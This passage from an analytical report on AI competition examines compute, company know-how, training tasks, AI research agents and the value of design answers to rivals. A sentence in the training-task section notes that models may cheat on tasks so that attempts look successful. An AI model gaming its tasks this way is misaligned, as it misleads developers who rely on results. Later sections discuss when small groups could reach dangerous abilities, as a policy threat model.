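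Early attempts often went badly. One laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful", meaning that people had AI write copies of websites without checking them properly. Models have improved a lot since January 2026. In its maze game, GPT-6 Astra wrote programs that amounted to a working model of an unfamiliar environment, and it corrected that model against the real environment. But a company's accounting system is harder to copy correctly than that game, which has fixed rules and a clear goal. ARC Prize cautions that its games don't represent the complexity of the real world.

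Coding tasks are the easiest to produce in bulk. A model can add a bug to a working program and ask another model to fix it, with the original program as the answer. For tools that are difficult to copy, a language model can make up the tool's replies, another technique covered in Brown's talk. Developers can also share their environments. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, Prime Intellect's staff discuss their public hub for environments, which they want any company to be able to use. Sequoia is an investment firm and its account is friendly, but a growing public collection would help small rivals most, since leaders can already pay for their own.

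Checking the tasks is harder to automate. If no attempt succeeds, the task may be very difficult or impossible. One founder dealt with this by having another person try to solve the task without seeing the answer. If many attempts succeed, the model may have cheated in all of them. An AI checker can read the attempts, but it may miss the same problems as the AI that wrote the grader.

Suppose a model writes 10,000 tasks, half of them flawed, and finding the flaws takes $100 of compute per task. If we ignore the cost of writing them, the 5,000 sound tasks then cost $200 each, the bottom of the price range for typical tasks in January. Training on them still takes $12 million of compute, now over 90% of the total. Cheap AI-written tasks would therefore mostly help developers that have spare chips but too few good tasks. A rival short of chips would save a few million dollars but still need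 the same compute for training.

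## Company know-how and engineering skill

Besides a design, chips and training tasks, a developer needs people who can make them work together. Nobody can measure that skill directly, so researchers compare how much performance companies get from the same amount of compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson did this for 809 models in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They conclude that which developer leads depends mostly on compute, and that company know-how matters more for making small models efficient. Yet Meta and xAI both fell behind the leaders despite having enormous numbers of chips.

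### How the study separates compute from know-how

Mertens and colleagues used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. They corrected the scores for lucky guesses and converted them to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. They then assumed that a model's log-odds depend on how much compute its training took, when it came out, which company built it, and whatever else is peculiar to that model:

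Y = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

Y is the log-odds and C is the training compute. The term δ is the same for all models released in the same period, so it captures progress that every developer shares. The term ν is the same for all models from one company. Ten major developers each have their own ν, and a group of small developers is the baseline. The remainder, ε, is specific to the model.

The study's estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to a model's log-odds of a right answer. This multiplies the odds by e^0.79, or about 2.2. A model that scores 50% has one right answer for every wrong one. With ten times the compute, it would have about 2.2 right answers for every wrong one and score 2.2/3.2, or about 69%. A model that already scores 90% would rise only to about 95%.

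By the same equation, an advantage of δ in log-odds from any other source has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(δ/β). Models from the last period, which ended in March 2025, scored 0.69 higher in log-odds than similar models from the first, so shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

### Where know-how made the most difference

Mertens and colleagues estimated the contributions of compute, period and company by adding them to the equation in every possible order and averaging how much each one improved the fit. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the differences in scores, the company explains 14%, and nearly half remains unexplained. Among major developers alone, compute explains 45%.

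Compute has a much larger role in the best models. Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top model of the first period, scored 30.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top model of the last, scored 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. By the study's figures, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute, which alone would have added 2.9. Shared progress added 0.7 and the change of company 0.3, while factors specific to GPT-4.5 subtracted 1.3. In the study's accounting, compute contributed 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's, which is the basis for the claim that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier.

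Small models depend more on know-how. Among major developers, the least compute needed to score 15% fell about 50-fold between Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Company know-how and shared progress contributed about equally to this reduction.

Company effects in the main regression reach about 61×. The table converts some of them into compute, relative to small developers. Its ranges come from the standard errors, with β held fixed.

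| Developer | Estimated efficiency | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61× | 41× to 92× |
| Microsoft | 60× | 37× to 99× |
| xAI | 13× | 0.2× to 950× |
| OpenAI | 10× | 0.2× to 550× |
| Anthropic | 9× | 0.2× to 380× |
| Google | 6× | 2× to 19× |
| Meta | 5× | 1× to 23× |
| DeepSeek | 2.3× | 0.6× to 8× |

The study's ranges for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too wide to show whether the leading laboratories have any know-how that their rivals lack. The results are clear only for Nvidia and Microsoft, neither of which had the leading models.

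Two models from the same company can also differ greatly in efficiency. After allowing for compute and release date, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Some of that difference may come from errors in the data, because ε includes them along with real variation between models. If all of it were real, even an experienced company could not count on repeating its best results.

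### How far to trust these results

Some of those mistakes are large. Mertens and colleagues took the figures for 16 models from a website that estimates them, including about 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5. At the speed DeepSeek measured on its H800s, Epoch AI's assumptions about GPT-4.5's chips and training time give between about 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The higher number is about a seventh of the website's estimate.

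With these lower figures and the study's own value of β, compute is still the main cause of GPT-4.5's gain over Llama 2, accounting for 67% to 88% of it. The correction would also remove between half and nearly all of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency, so some of the 41-fold variation within companies is probably not real.

The figure Mertens and colleagues give for DeepSeek's V3, 10^25.8 FLOP, has a different problem. That is what the usual formula for training compute gives when it counts all of the model's parameters. Counting only the parameters that process each token gives the earlier figure of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, one-eighteenth as much.

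This error affects one of the study's main robustness checks. When Mertens and colleagues drop the estimated figures for closed models, V3 becomes the top model of the last period, and compute seems to explain about 80% of its gain over Llama 2. With the correct figure, compute explains only about a quarter of the gain. V3 used four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, so most of its improvement must have come from better methods, data and engineering. These calculations are rough, because correcting every mixture-of-experts model would change β. They suggest that OpenAI reached the top mainly through compute and that the best open model came fairly close mainly through efficiency.

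Extra compute may also improve scores less for large models. Among the major developers' larger models, β is 0.47 instead of 0.79, and ten times the compute raises a score of 50% to only 61%. Errors in the compute figures could explain some of the drop in β, because noise in a measurement tends to shrink its estimated effect.

The sample is also less varied than it looks, because about 770 of the entries are built on only 211 base models. Many developers fine-tune someone else's model and release the result. The main results also rely on a single test. On a mathematics test that the study used as a check, shared progress was worth 11× and the variation within companies rose to 186×.

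The analysis by Mertens and colleagues includes almost no reasoning models. It leaves out ten, including OpenAI's o1, because the data do not include the extra compute such models use to reason. When those ten are included, scale accounts for less of the progress at the frontier, though it remains the largest factor. The compute formula also omits the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, which has become a major use of compute since the period the data cover.

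Even an accurate estimate of the company effect would include private data, engineering skill and the use of other models in training, as well as design ideas. For example, Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and training the remainder to imitate the original. The compute recorded for Minitron 4B is enough to process only about 100 billion tokens, so it leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. A rival that learned Nvidia's method would still need a large model to start from. Microsoft likewise trained its small Phi models partly on text written by larger ones.

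### Meta after Llama 4

Another way to study know-how is to look at companies that have plenty of chips but poor results. In Mertens and colleagues' figures, Meta had the lowest company effect among the larger models of nine major developers, and OpenAI's advantage over Meta was equivalent to using about 31 times as much compute. Errors in the data make the size of this gap unreliable. But Meta's low ranking may have been an early sign of trouble, because the data end in March 2025, a month before its difficulties became obvious.

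Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and many developers found it weaker than Meta's published results suggested. The version that had done well on the Arena leaderboard was an experimental one tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. Meta also postponed Behemoth, the largest model in the family.

Llama 4 used a mixture-of-experts design, as DeepSeek-V3 did. DeepSeek had published its design and its reasoning method by then, so Meta had access to the main public ideas, though it might have lacked ideas that competitors kept secret.

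Meta responded by recruiting researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Apple. In June 2025 it also paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and put Scale's head, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs.

The new unit's first model came out on April 8, 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* describes it as a reasoning model that can use tools and coordinate several agents. An upgrade followed in July, and *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* says the company built it for agent tasks. In October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) claimed state-of-the-art results on personal and professional agent tasks.

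These are the company's own claims, but outside opinion had improved too. In *Meta's Complicated AI Context*, a column written before Muse Wonder, Siegler (2026) called the speed of Meta's return to "near the frontier" impressive, but he doubted that Meta could turn its models into products people want.

Meta's smallest new model, Muse Ember, fits the finding that know-how improves small models most. According to Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026), it matches the best score of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost. Meta estimated its own model's cost, and a low price may also reflect a low profit margin.

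### Ideas, skill or management

Meta's hiring drive took place about nine months before Muse Spark came out. If Meta lacked skilled people, it took roughly that long to find them, organize them and train a competitive model. A leaked design in April 2025 would have saved little of that time unless Meta already had people who could use it.

However, Meta's recovery doesn't prove that skill was what it had lacked. The new staff probably brought unpublished ideas, and Meta also changed its leadership, bought more chips and had another year to learn from everyone else. The extra chips are the weakest explanation, because competitors were buying more too and Meta still caught up. The other changes happened together, so nobody can separate their effects using only Meta's history.

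Meta almost certainly had enough staff. *“公司把我们当狗用！”Meta上下都在质疑扎男的AI冒进* (李, June 2026) summarized press reports that Meta had laid off about 10% of its staff and forced a similar number to move into a new Applied AI unit, where their work included writing problems for AI models and grading the answers. A company that assigns experienced programmers to such work has plenty of programmers but too few good training tasks, or at least its managers think so.

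Bad management is another possible explanation, but the timing fits poorly. Orosz (2026), in *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?*, blames the company's leaders for wrecking a successful engineering culture. He dates the damage to around April 2026, a year after Llama 4. In June, iTech Post's *Mark Zuckerberg Admits Meta Made Mistakes During Major AI Transformation and Restructuring* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg had admitted to mistakes in the restructuring. Yet Meta released two stronger models in the following four months. Either the damage takes longer to appear, or a fairly small group of specialists can build a frontier model while much of the company is unhappy.

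Other management failures could still have occurred before Llama 4, such as unrealistic deadlines or teams competing for the same chips. A predictor's results could support delaying a release, but executives would still have to act on them.

### xAI's chips and xAI's efficiency

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it started with only the know-how its first employees brought. It was very good at building computing clusters quickly. By its own account, it built a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis in 122 days. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, a model near the frontier.

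GPT-5 soon performed about as well as xAI's model with a fifth of the training compute. At the growth rates assumed earlier, the leaders' effective compute would take five to eight months to grow by that factor. A company with less compute would have fallen behind because of this inefficiency, but xAI made up for it by using more chips.

xAI could not do so indefinitely. In 2026 its Grok 4.7 was far behind OpenAI's best models on ARC-AGI-3, though the model's harness may partly explain the gap. At least half of xAI's 12 founders had left by February 2026, so the company may have lost knowledge as well as leadership.

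Mertens and colleagues' results conflict with this account. In their analysis of major developers' larger models, xAI has the highest company effect. Its first models may really have been efficient, and it may have fallen behind later, when reinforcement learning became more important. The guesses about closed models' compute could also be wrong.

### Why know-how is hard to write down

Engineers have a lot of tacit knowledge, which they use without having put it into words. Someone who has watched many training runs may see the loss jump and know whether it will recover by itself or whether to stop and go back to an earlier copy of the model. The same engineer might not be able to explain the rule behind that judgment.

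Know-how limits what other people can learn from publications. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser. None succeeded using published articles alone. Every laboratory that got one to work had been in contact with people who had already done it, and some that had such contact still failed. The articles' writers didn't know which details a newcomer would get wrong; they weren't trying to mislead anyone.

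A team training a large model can get many details wrong. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, about one every three hours, and most were caused by faulty hardware. At that rate, a team that needs 20 minutes to recover each time would lose 11% of the run, while one that needs an hour would lose 32%. The faster team would get about 1.3 times as much training from the same chips, a larger gain than Gundlach and colleagues measured for many algorithmic changes.

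Meta said it kept the chips training more than 90% of the time, so in 2024 it did not lack the skill to run a cluster. But a company that runs a cluster well may still be poor at choosing data or training a model to reason.

Hiring transfers tacit knowledge better than documents do because a recruit can respond to problems that a document's writer didn't anticipate. The recruit can look at the new employer's training run, notice that something is missing and answer questions about it.

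A single recruit may not bring enough know-how, though. Hundreds of people work on a frontier model, and each knows only part of the process. Some of what they know is about internal tools that the new employer doesn't have. Hiring several people who have worked together avoids part of this problem, and buying a whole company avoids more of it.

Even buying a company may not secure its know-how. Meta bought Manus, a startup with Chinese roots that makes an AI agent, but China blocked the deal. Siegler wonders whether Meta controlled Manus long enough to copy its technology before having to give it back. Meta could have copied the code quickly, as people did when Anthropic's Claude Code leaked. Learning why the team built it that way would take longer and would depend on team members who might now leave.

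### What companies pay for skilled people

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He had a reason to make a competitor look desperate, and Meta said such sums were for a few leadership roles. If the figure is right, one bonus would have been about 18 times the $5.6 million compute cost that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model.

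Such an offer can make sense because skilled people make compute more productive. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on research compute, and one person's judgment makes that compute 1% more productive. That person is worth $100 million a year to the company. At a company that spends $100 million a year, the same improvement is worth $1 million. Companies with the most chips can therefore afford to outbid others for engineers, and a rival with little compute tends to lose its best ones.

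High pay is evidence that these researchers are scarce, but it doesn't show how much of their value comes from design ideas. A company may also pay to keep a researcher away from competitors or to persuade others to join.

Money doesn't determine every move between AI companies. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, reported in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as from Anthropic to OpenAI. By Business Insider's count that year, only 3 of the 14 people who wrote Meta's original Llama paper still worked at the company. Several had gone to Mistral, which was much smaller and had far less compute.

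When people leave a company, it keeps their code and documents, so their departure hurts most when their knowledge is tacit. Meta lost the original Llama team before Llama 4, which makes it more plausible that a shortage of experienced people helped cause that model's failure. But this is only one case, and the team's successors had trained Llama 3 successfully.

### Whether AI agents can supply the skill

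A rival that can't hire experienced engineers might use AI agents instead. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company's research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The agents were especially good at troubleshooting the company's own research systems. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them.

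This is a clear example of software replacing help that people used to get from experienced colleagues. But someone still had to intervene to guide the agents at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI's November figures cover work that agents finished without such help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing code to run and serve models.

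To see what these rates mean for a researcher's time, suppose that checking an agent's work takes 10% as long as doing the task and that the researcher redoes every failed task from the beginning.

| Work | Completed unaided | Researcher's time still needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 31% | 3.2× |
| Tasks of two to four hours | 46% | 64% | 1.6× |
| Tasks of four to eight hours | 35% | 75% | 1.3× |
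| Code for serving models | 25% | 85% | 1.2× |

With the agents' help, a researcher who splits the day equally between monitoring and writing serving code would work 1.7 times as fast. Even if the agents became perfect at monitoring, the researcher would work only 2.1 times as fast, because writing serving code would take most of the remaining time. A developer without people who can write such code would therefore still need to hire some.

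The rates may misstate the agents' ability. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. If they hand over harder work as the agents improve, the figures understate progress. But people tend not to delegate tasks they expect an agent to fail, so the rates for all research work are probably lower. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI also says humans are still central to AI development.

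OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount. If compute makes up two-thirds of research spending, as Ho and Whitfill guess, then in their intermediate case losing 30% of compute cuts research effort by roughly 21%, and losing 40% of the people cuts it by roughly 16%. To make up for these losses, agents would have to raise effort by about 19% to 27%. This roughly agrees with the table, since making every researcher 1.6 times as fast would raise effort by 17%.

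Rivals can rent similar agents. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluate publicly available models and find that abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. A small developer could soon buy much of the general engineering skill that it can't hire.

Agents would relieve a rival's shortage of engineers but increase its demand for compute, which it would have to pay for. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day in October at list prices, and those at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Usage has recently doubled about once a month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. For a team of 50 working 250 days a year, the October median comes to $30 million, about a fifth of what MiniMax spent on R&D compute in a year. OpenAI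 pays less than list price because it runs its own models, while most rivals would have to pay a supplier or use their own chips.

AI agents may also make know-how easier to copy. An engineer who fixes a broken training run may leave no record of how, whereas an agent leaves a log of everything it tried that other agents can learn from. A company with years of these logs would have an advantage that doesn't depend on keeping particular employees, but the logs would be much easier to steal than an engineer's experience.

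A predictor could supply some of this skill without taking any actions. Given the logs of a training run, it could estimate whether a jump in the loss is dangerous and what probably caused it. This is close to the monitoring work at which agents already succeed most often, and it might help a small team without experienced engineers more than a new architecture would. Writing fast code for serving a model does require action, because someone has to run each version on the actual chips, see what breaks and try again.

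## What a design answer would be worth to different rivals

Depending on what a rival lacks, the same design answer could help it as much as having ten times its compute, or not at all. Published views on the value of design secrets also differ widely, partly because some people mean everything a leader discovers over several years, while a predictor's answer may describe only one method.

### Are secrets worth a larger cluster?

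Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Lock Down the Labs* (2024), a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that stealing American laboratories' algorithmic secrets would be worth as much to China as a cluster at least ten times larger. He thought that if the laboratories kept their secrets, the advantage could easily be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute. He guessed that export controls had raised the cost of compute for Chinese developers about threefold.

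Aschenbrenner assumed that better algorithms multiply efficiency by about 3.2 each year. At that rate, a gain of 10× takes two years and a gain of 100× takes four. He expected American laboratories to be years ahead because they had stopped publishing, so the gain he estimated includes everything they would learn in that time. In 2026, CAISI measured a lead of only eight months. At his rate, that lead would be worth 2.2×, even if none of it came from having more chips.

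The short lead doesn't refute him, because he also predicted that the secrets would leak, and called this probably the most likely way for China to stay competitive. The method behind reasoning models, for example, was worth about 10× on some tests, but competitors began to match it within two months of its release. If OpenAI could have sold the product without revealing that the method worked, its advantage might have come close to his lower figure.

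In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organization RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that a rival with the leaders' methods could make up for worse hardware. Their example is DeepSeek, though it shows what a developer can do with published methods and its own ideas, not with stolen ones. They don't estimate what any particular method is worth, but they note that some methods give an advantage for only weeks before competitors discover or surpass them, while other methods may stay valuable for years.

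Anson Ho of Epoch AI doubts that copied ideas can close a tenfold gap in compute, mainly because the leaders can use most of those ideas too. He says a breakthrough as large as reasoning models might be an exception, but notes that OpenAI, which made that breakthrough, had plenty of compute.

Much of what Aschenbrenner and Ho say is compatible because they make different comparisons. Aschenbrenner compares a rival that has the secrets with the same rival without them, while Ho compares the rival with the leader. A method that everyone adopts can therefore be worth a lot by Aschenbrenner's measure and nothing by Ho's. They do disagree about how far ahead a leader could get by keeping its methods secret.

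### A laboratory with the leader's compute

Suppose a laboratory has as many chips as the leader but hasn't learned how to train a reasoning model. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pre-training compute to match o1 on science and mathematics tests. On tasks like these, the laboratory therefore has about a tenth of the leader's effective compute, despite having equal hardware. It is limited by the missing method, and learning that method could close the whole gap.

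How many months this saves depends on how soon the laboratory would have learned the method anyway. If the leader already sells a reasoning model, the savings might match the earlier seven-month example, in which a verdict that the method works saves two months and a recipe with good settings saves three and a half. If the leader would otherwise have kept the method internal for ten more months, each answer saves an additional ten months, provided the laboratory would not have discovered the method itself.

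The laboratory also needs people who can use the answer. Meta took about nine months to go from its hiring drive to a competitive model, so a laboratory that is still building its team might gain very little at first.

Learning that a method fails is worth much less. Suppose the laboratory spends 90% of its research compute on experiments and is investigating 40 questions that each take the same amount of compute. Learning the answer to one would free enough compute to make its final training run 1.2 times as large. If effective compute at the frontier grows 12- to 40-fold a year, that gain equals less than a month of growth.

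A predictor's verdicts may also change how much risk a large laboratory takes. Ho suggests that developers with little compute are more willing to try untested methods because they lose less when a training run fails. A predictor that a large laboratory trusted would make it safer for that laboratory to try such methods too, removing one of the few advantages of being small.

### A developer with a tenth of the compute

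Compute is what limits a developer like DeepSeek, which knows the published methods and can run a large cluster but has a tenth of the leader's compute.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Dario Amodei as saying that frontier companies often find efficiency gains of about 1.2×, sometimes 2×, and occasionally 10×. A recipe that doubles efficiency at every scale would therefore be a fairly good answer. It would save this developer two to three months, on the same assumption about the frontier's growth.

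A new architecture might help less. Suppose it is worth 3× with the leader's compute, and its gain shrinks by a factor of 2.5 for every tenfold reduction in compute, as in the earlier illustration. The smaller developer, with a tenth of the leader's compute, then gains only 1.2×, or less than a month.

If distillation has already tripled Chinese developers' effective compute, a complete account of the leader's training methods would be worth at most the remaining 3.5× to this developer, and probably less, because it would not include the data. If distillation has helped them less, the chip shortage explains more of their lag and the leader's methods are worth less. These figures assume a tenfold gap in chips; if the gap is only sixfold, the upper limit rises to about 6×, which is still below Aschenbrenner's 10×.

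### A small group with a rented cluster

A group that rents 256 H800 chips at $2 an hour pays about $4.5 million a year. It would need more than 14 months to repeat DeepSeek-V3's pre-training, so it would do better to train an existing open-weight model further. Shortages of both chips and skilled engineers are likely to limit such a group.

Such a group would gain nothing from a new architecture, because it can't easily change the structure of a model that someone else has trained. Training its own model with the new architecture wouldn't help either. Under the assumption above, an architecture worth 3× to the leader is worth only about 0.5× with a hundredth of the leader's compute, so the group should keep using the old one. Some methods help at every size, but the group can find most of them in published papers. One example, from Epoch AI, is layer normalization, which sped up the much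 smaller networks of 2016 and is still widely used.

Answers about the later stages of training are more useful. Repeating the training that turned V3 into R1 would take this cluster 24 days and cost about $295,000. Learning in advance that such a run would fail would save the whole amount. A recipe that doubled efficiency would cut a successful run to 12 days. Without it, the group, which isn't adding chips, would have to wait four to eight months for the same gain from software progress, if efficiency improves by 3 to 10 times a year.

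Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out methods of this sort, along with harnesses and prompting techniques, because they are cheap and fairly simple. They warn that even individuals could use these methods to get much more out of public models. A harness also works immediately, without training. Two harness features nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of puzzle games. Those features were already public, however, and nobody has calculated how much extra compute would produce a similar improvement.

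The table assumes that every answer is correct, the rival trusts it, and the leader gains nothing new from it. The developer with a tenth of the compute spends 70% of its research budget on 40 equal sets of experiments, and a verdict saves it one of those sets.

| Kind of answer | Leader's compute, but lacks a 10× method | A tenth of the compute | 256 rented chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict that a method works | 10×, 2 months sooner | 1.06×, about a week | Up to one training run, 24 days |
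| Negative result | 1.2×, under a month | 1.06×, about a week | One training run, 24 days |
| Recipe | 10×, 3.5 months sooner | 2×, 2 to 3 months | 2×, 4 to 8 months |
| New architecture | 3×, 4 to 5 months | 1.2×, under a month | Nothing |
| Harness layout | Little, if its own is already good | Little, if its own is already good | Up to triple the score on some tests, within days |

Both larger developers would also benefit late from the new architecture, since they would have to pre-train a model before using it. The two large entries in the first column apply only if the laboratory has missed something as important as reasoning. If the laboratory lacked only one of Amodei's 1.2× methods, the recipe would be worth less than a month.

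### If a new kind of AI needs little compute

These estimates assume that future systems resemble today's language models. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects a different kind of AI that would learn more like the brain does and need about a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so training the new system would take about 2 × 10^22, which the group with 256 chips could do in a little over two days.

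Byrnes points to the human brain as proof that such a method exists. One brain design, which has to fit in a fairly small genome, let people invent farming, science and computers without being redesigned for each task. He thinks that once the new kind of AI can do anything impressive, at most 30 person-years of further research would make it superintelligent. Tens of thousands of people and organizations could then afford to train one. A small group would therefore gain more from an answer that described the method than from any number of chips it could hope to buy.

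Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment that people would build an inefficient version first. He expects someone with a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. He notes that the basic design of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, but finding it took many years of research.

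Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) gives another reason to expect the leaders to benefit. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and developers spent most of that time scaling up. The chips now exist, so a leading laboratory could quickly apply them to a new method. But Alexander also expects laboratories to avoid risking a new approach while language models keep improving with scale. A leader might therefore ignore a design answer that a small group would use.

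A predictor could also weaken Greenblatt's reply. He expects the first version to be inefficient because people find improvements gradually, but a detailed answer could describe an efficient version from the start. Such an answer would be hard to produce because the predictor would have no results from such systems to learn from, and it might only be able to suggest experiments. Still, the small group might be able to afford those experiments. Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that a training run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, perhaps as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 in 2025. Such a run would use 15 times the compute Byrnes's figure implies but cost less than 5% of the group's yearly budget.

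If Byrnes is right, more compute might help the leader build the new kind of AI first, but it wouldn't keep others from following. He guesses that this kind of AI is 5 to 25 years away, and it may not exist. I would treat this case as unlikely, but in it a single design answer could be worth more than everything in the table.

### If a rival gets many answers

A rival that can question the predictor directly will ask for more than one answer. If gains multiplied perfectly, 13 answers worth 1.2× each would make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, but in practice the gains overlap. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the set of transformer changes that Forethought cites achieved less than a quarter of its expected gain. The larger change from an LSTM to a modern transformer achieved about two-thirds.

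| Gain from each answer | Answers needed for 10× with no overlap | If two-thirds of the gain remains | If less than a quarter remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 13 | 19 | Over 50 |
| 2× | 4 | 5 | About 15 |

Someone with direct access to a predictor could realistically get even 50 answers, so the better reply is that most of them would not be exclusive. Answers that describe what the leader already does stop helping once the rival has caught up on methods, which for today's Chinese developers would probably be after a gain of 3.5× or less. Beyond that, the rival needs methods that the leader doesn't have, and the leader may be asking the same predictor. The leader can also test more combinations of methods to see which work together.

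This reply fails if the rival asks specifically for methods that work best with little compute, because the leader would gain little from adopting them. Nobody knows how many such methods exist or how much they could help when combined.

### If the danger lies at a fixed level

More compute can keep the leader ahead, but it doesn't stop others from eventually reaching any given level of ability. That lead matters little if the worry is that a careless or malicious group will be able to do something dangerous, such as develop a biological weapon. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, if software progress is very fast, then soon after leading models became good enough to help novices make such weapons, the novices would have enough compute to train equally capable models themselves.

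Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The cluster of 256 chips can do about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, a hundredth of that. The group has to wait until better methods have cut the requirement a hundredfold. A design answer that provided part of that saving would shorten the wait.

| Fall in the compute needed | Wait without an answer | Wait with a 3× answer |
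|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 50 months | 38 months |
| 16× a year | 20 months | 15 months |
| 60× a year | 13 months | 10 months |

The group would then need another year to train the model. In the middle case, effective compute at the frontier would grow at least 60-fold during the wait alone. The group would be far behind the leader but would still have the dangerous ability.

Some evidence suggests that the compute requirement falls very quickly. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* reports that including small developers raises the 50-fold fall in the compute needed for a low score to nearly 8,000-fold in about two years. Much of the larger figure probably comes from small models trained on the outputs of larger ones, and it leaves out the compute used to train those larger models. Scher, who measured the 16× and 60× rates used in the table, accepts commenters'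 objections that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the tests and that test questions leak into training data over time. Both would make progress look faster than it is. The compute needed for a dangerous ability that requires long practical work may also fall more slowly than the compute needed for a test score.

The main reply is that fast progress makes each answer less important. The 3× answer saves a year in the slowest case but only about three months in the fastest, because the group would soon have managed without it. Fast progress therefore reduces the harm one answer can do, but it also shortens the time a compute advantage protects people.

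The group may not need to train the model itself. On tests of hacking, the best open-weight models perform about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. If an open model gained the dangerous ability after a similar delay, it would be available long before the group could train its own, even in the fastest case. An answer about pre-training would then save the group no time, and one about further training or a harness would be more useful. So the objection is right that a shortage of compute delays small groups but doesn't keep them below a fixed level.

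### If AI agents do the engineering

A correct design is of little use to a rival whose staff can't make it work, but AI agents might be able to do that for them. A laboratory with plenty of chips would benefit most, since it could use the design without spending months hiring. If agents had halved the nine months Meta took to recover, a design it received at the start would have become useful more than four months earlier.

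Agents would help the small group too, but they could cost more than its chips. If ten researchers each used as much agent work as the median OpenAI researcher, $2,400 a day, the bill would be $6 million over 250 working days, compared with the $4.5 million the group pays for its chips. Agents can also propose and write experiments faster than a small cluster can run them, so the chips may limit the group sooner than before.

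Ho replies that the leaders can run more of the best AI systems to speed up their own research, which could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in compute stays the same. In April 2026 he thought these gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet large, and expected that to change within a few years. Leaders may also have stronger agents they haven't released. Agents therefore make design answers easier for everyone to use, but they don't obviously help a rival with few chips catch up. If the price of agent work fell tenfold, the group of ten would spend $600,000 a year on it, and most of its budget would again go to chips.
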